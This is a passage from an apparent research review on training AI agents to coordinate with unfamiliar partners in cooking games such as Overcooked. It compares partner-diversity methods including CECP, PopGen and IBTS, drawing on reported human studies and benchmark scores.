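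A study with human players found a similar mismatch using the JSD of action probabilities. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* introduces Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which trains self-play partners in many randomly generated kitchens. A learning agent then trains with these partners, also in varied kitchens. The table compares partner populations in the two kitchens from the human study, with the JSD of the most similar pair in brackets.

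| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CECP | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.334 (0.131) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.377 (0.137) |
| MEP | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.366 (0.136) |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.493 (0.179) |

CECP's partners were the least diverse in both kitchens by both measures, yet its learning agent worked best with people. Each of the 73 participants played in one of the kitchens with six agents, for 200 time steps each. Across the two kitchens, they scored significantly more with CECP than with any other agent. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of its five competitors had trained specifically for them.

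This doesn't mean that similar partners are better, because CECP's learning agent had practised in far more kitchens and had an extra training objective. Varied environments can partly substitute for varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single self-play agent on kitchens from a generator with about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. The agent did better in cross-play than agents trained with diverse partners in a fixed kitchen. An agent may not keep a habit such as always using the left counter if the counters keep moving during training.

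But varied environments can't settle an arbitrary choice between two equally good options. The CECP study includes a foraging task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals, much like the two-door game. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions did well with new positions but got lower returns with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, their return was about half that of CECP. Adding a population of partners therefore helped, even though those partners differed only in random seed and amount of training.

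### Variety that strangers don't share

A population can be very diverse and still leave out the conventions that matter. Suppose strangers in a game with ten doors always choose door 1 or door 2. A population with one team for each of those two doors has a JSD of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. One with a team for each of the other eight doors has a JSD of ln 8 ≈ 2.08, but it doesn't prepare the learning agent for any stranger it will meet. Human players may also favour a few conventions. In the CoMeDi user study, most participants' play was closest to the same convention.

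The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from PopGen, a method by Teiletche and colleagues in which a language model writes partners as programs. In Overcooked, they trained learning agents with pools of eight partners. They varied the number of different partners from one to eight and filled the remaining places with copies, which kept the amount of training the same. They repeated the whole procedure, including generating the partners, five times for each number.

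Every learning agent trained with only one or two different partners scored about zero with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, the score with the worst unfamiliar partner rose sharply, reaching 39 on average. Adding a fourth partner raised the average score by 34 per cent, but adding more improved it little. The diversity of the partners' descriptions also levelled off after four. Overcooked has only a few basic jobs, so a small population may cover most of them.

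PopGen also shows two ways random seeds can fail to produce diversity. In a task where two agents meet at one of four landmarks, Teiletche and colleagues trained five sets of four self-play teams. On average, each set covered 2.8 landmarks. If each team chose a landmark at random, the expected number would be 2.7, so the duplicates look like bad luck, and training more teams would probably find the missing landmarks. In Overcooked, however, all 20 self-play teams spent most of their effort fetching onions and putting them in pots. More seeds would not help much if training keeps leading to the same behaviour.

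Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi in four environments, each with four hand-written test partners. PopGen had the highest average score in every environment and outscored the other methods with 14 of the 16 partners. In Overcooked and the landmark task, its lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs. The Overcooked scores also show that a single partner can strongly affect the average.

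| Test partner in Overcooked | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 |

PopGen's lead comes from the partner that loads onions and starts the pot. Without that partner, PopGen would average 47 and CoMeDi 88. PopGen's lowest score with any partner was still higher than CoMeDi's, averaging 31 compared with 11, but it varied widely between runs.

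The test partners may also favour PopGen, because both they and the training partners play simple roles that are easy to describe in words, such as loading the pot or serving soup. The two sets are similar in this way even though Teiletche and colleagues wrote the test partners without a language model and never showed them to the model that generated the training partners. People may differ in ways that are harder to describe, such as when they give way in a narrow corridor. PopGen has no human study to test this.

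Varied descriptions were not enough by themselves. Teiletche and colleagues used one set of descriptions to make two populations of partners. For one, a language model wrote each partner's program. For the other, it wrote reward functions, and reinforcement learning trained the partners. The same model judged that the programs followed their descriptions in 66 per cent of test episodes, compared with 43 per cent for the trained partners. The programs also produced better learning agents in all four environments.

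### Partners who can't do the task

Differences between partners are less useful if none of them can do the task well. In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, serving made up less than half a per cent of each self-play team's recorded actions. These teams earned most of their reward from earlier steps, such as loading the pot. The learning agents that trained with them were used to partners who supplied the onions. In the test, these agents put almost no onions in the pot, so they scored zero with partners who only served. Better-trained teams might have served more soup without any diversity term, so this comparison can't separate the effects of a lack of variety from those of a lack of skill.

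Unskilled partners can still be useful if the population also contains skilled ones. CECP keeps early, middle and late checkpoints of its partners, and its learning agent responds to their differences in skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, where the partner can add the third. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup gets cooked.

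The quality-diversity population had much less variation in skill than the others, which may help explain its poor result. But variation in skill can't be the whole explanation, because among the other four populations, hidden-utility self-play had the least variation and the best coordination score.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* focuses on a related problem. When a reward comes only after a long chain of actions, teams may find many ways to behave differently without finding a good way to cooperate. The paper's method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), keeps a diversity bonus like MEP's and adds two other rewards. While the teams train, each agent earns a bonus when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. Later, the learning agent earns a bonus for moving play towards the habits of the best teams.

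To calculate the second bonus, a network estimates the probability p(m) that recent play came from team m. The method combines these probabilities with each team's normalised score S(m):

Q(h) = Σ p(m) S(m)

Here Q(h) is the quality of the recent play h, not a Q-value. The learning agent receives a bonus proportional to any rise in this quality over the next few steps. Suppose a left team scores 1 and a right team scores 0.8. If play at first resembles both equally, its quality is 0.90. If it then becomes 90 per cent likely to come from the left team, the quality rises by 0.08 to 0.98. This bonus encourages the agent to lead its partner towards a better convention, whereas most population methods train an agent to follow whatever convention its partner uses.

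IBTS helped most in Pipeline, a kitchen where agents must pass ingredients along a chain before they earn anything. With simulated partners, it scored 231.7 to MEP's 198.8 in teams of two, and 148.3 to MEP's 126.6 in teams of three. In the two-player version of Asymmetric Advantages, where the first rewards are easy to reach, plain self-play outscored IBTS, 800.9 to 775.7. With language models that imitated three personality types, IBTS averaged 186.9 and MEP 133.7.

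The human results were more mixed. Ten people played alone with each artificial agent, and another 20 played in pairs, with an artificial agent as the third member of the team. Each group played in three kitchens with IBTS, MEP and GAMMA, a method that uses a generative model to produce partners. Of the 12 comparisons between IBTS and the other two methods, four were significant:

- In two-player Pipeline, teams scored 251.4 with IBTS, 217.0 with MEP (p = 0.039) and 173.7 with GAMMA (p = 0.004).
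- In three-player Forced Coordination, they scored 479.1 with IBTS, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both).

These results support combining diversity with other training signals, but they don't show that diversity is unnecessary, because IBTS also uses it. In three-player Pipeline, all the trained agents still did worse than a simple handwritten strategy.

### Variety that the agent can't use

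In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, how an agent trained could matter more than which teams it trained with. They trained one agent with the soft-value teams one after another, using elastic weight consolidation, a standard method for reducing forgetting. It did 18.82 per cent worse than finetuning, whereas the agent that met those teams in random order did 42.26 per cent better. That difference of 61 percentage points is larger than the 35-point difference between Macop and random seeds.

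CECP supports the same conclusion. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that an earlier attempt to vary both partners and kitchens did not work well with standard networks. CECP also trains the learning agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's actions. Without this training objective, CECP's cross-play score was clearly lower. Predicting the next state may help the agent recognise its partner, but the agent's internal representation seems to capture the partner's general skill more than its specific intentions.

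This supports Hedayatian and colleagues' view that agents need help to learn about their partners. But their measure, the loss after a change of partner, can penalise agents that adapt quickly. If a right partner replaces a left partner after five rounds of the ten-round door game, the copying agent misses once and then switches to the right door, so it loses 1 point. An agent that copies its partner's first choice and never reconsiders misses all five remaining rounds and loses 5 points. By this measure, the second agent would appear more responsive to its partner, although the first is much better at adapting.

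Jing and colleagues tested whether two methods could learn to adapt from recorded play alone. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to imitate the whole history of another agent's learning. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from examples of play with the same partner. Neither updates its weights during the test, so any adaptation must come from the record of earlier episodes. The training partners came from four methods designed to produce varied partners: Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. The test partners followed hand-written rules.

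In OvercookedV2, both methods often did worse than agents that acted at random, and they didn't clearly improve over more episodes with the same partner. Changing the length of the history or showing them their partner's actions didn't solve the problem. OvercookedV2 penalises wrong deliveries, so an agent that confidently cooks the wrong recipe can do worse than one that rarely delivers anything.

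A varied set of training partners was therefore not enough for these two methods. But Jing and colleagues did not test a less varied set for comparison, and their test combined unfamiliar partners with a limited view of the kitchen and recipes that changed during play. Their results can't show whether the agents failed because their training partners varied too much or in the wrong ways, or because the methods could not have adapted to any new partner in this game.
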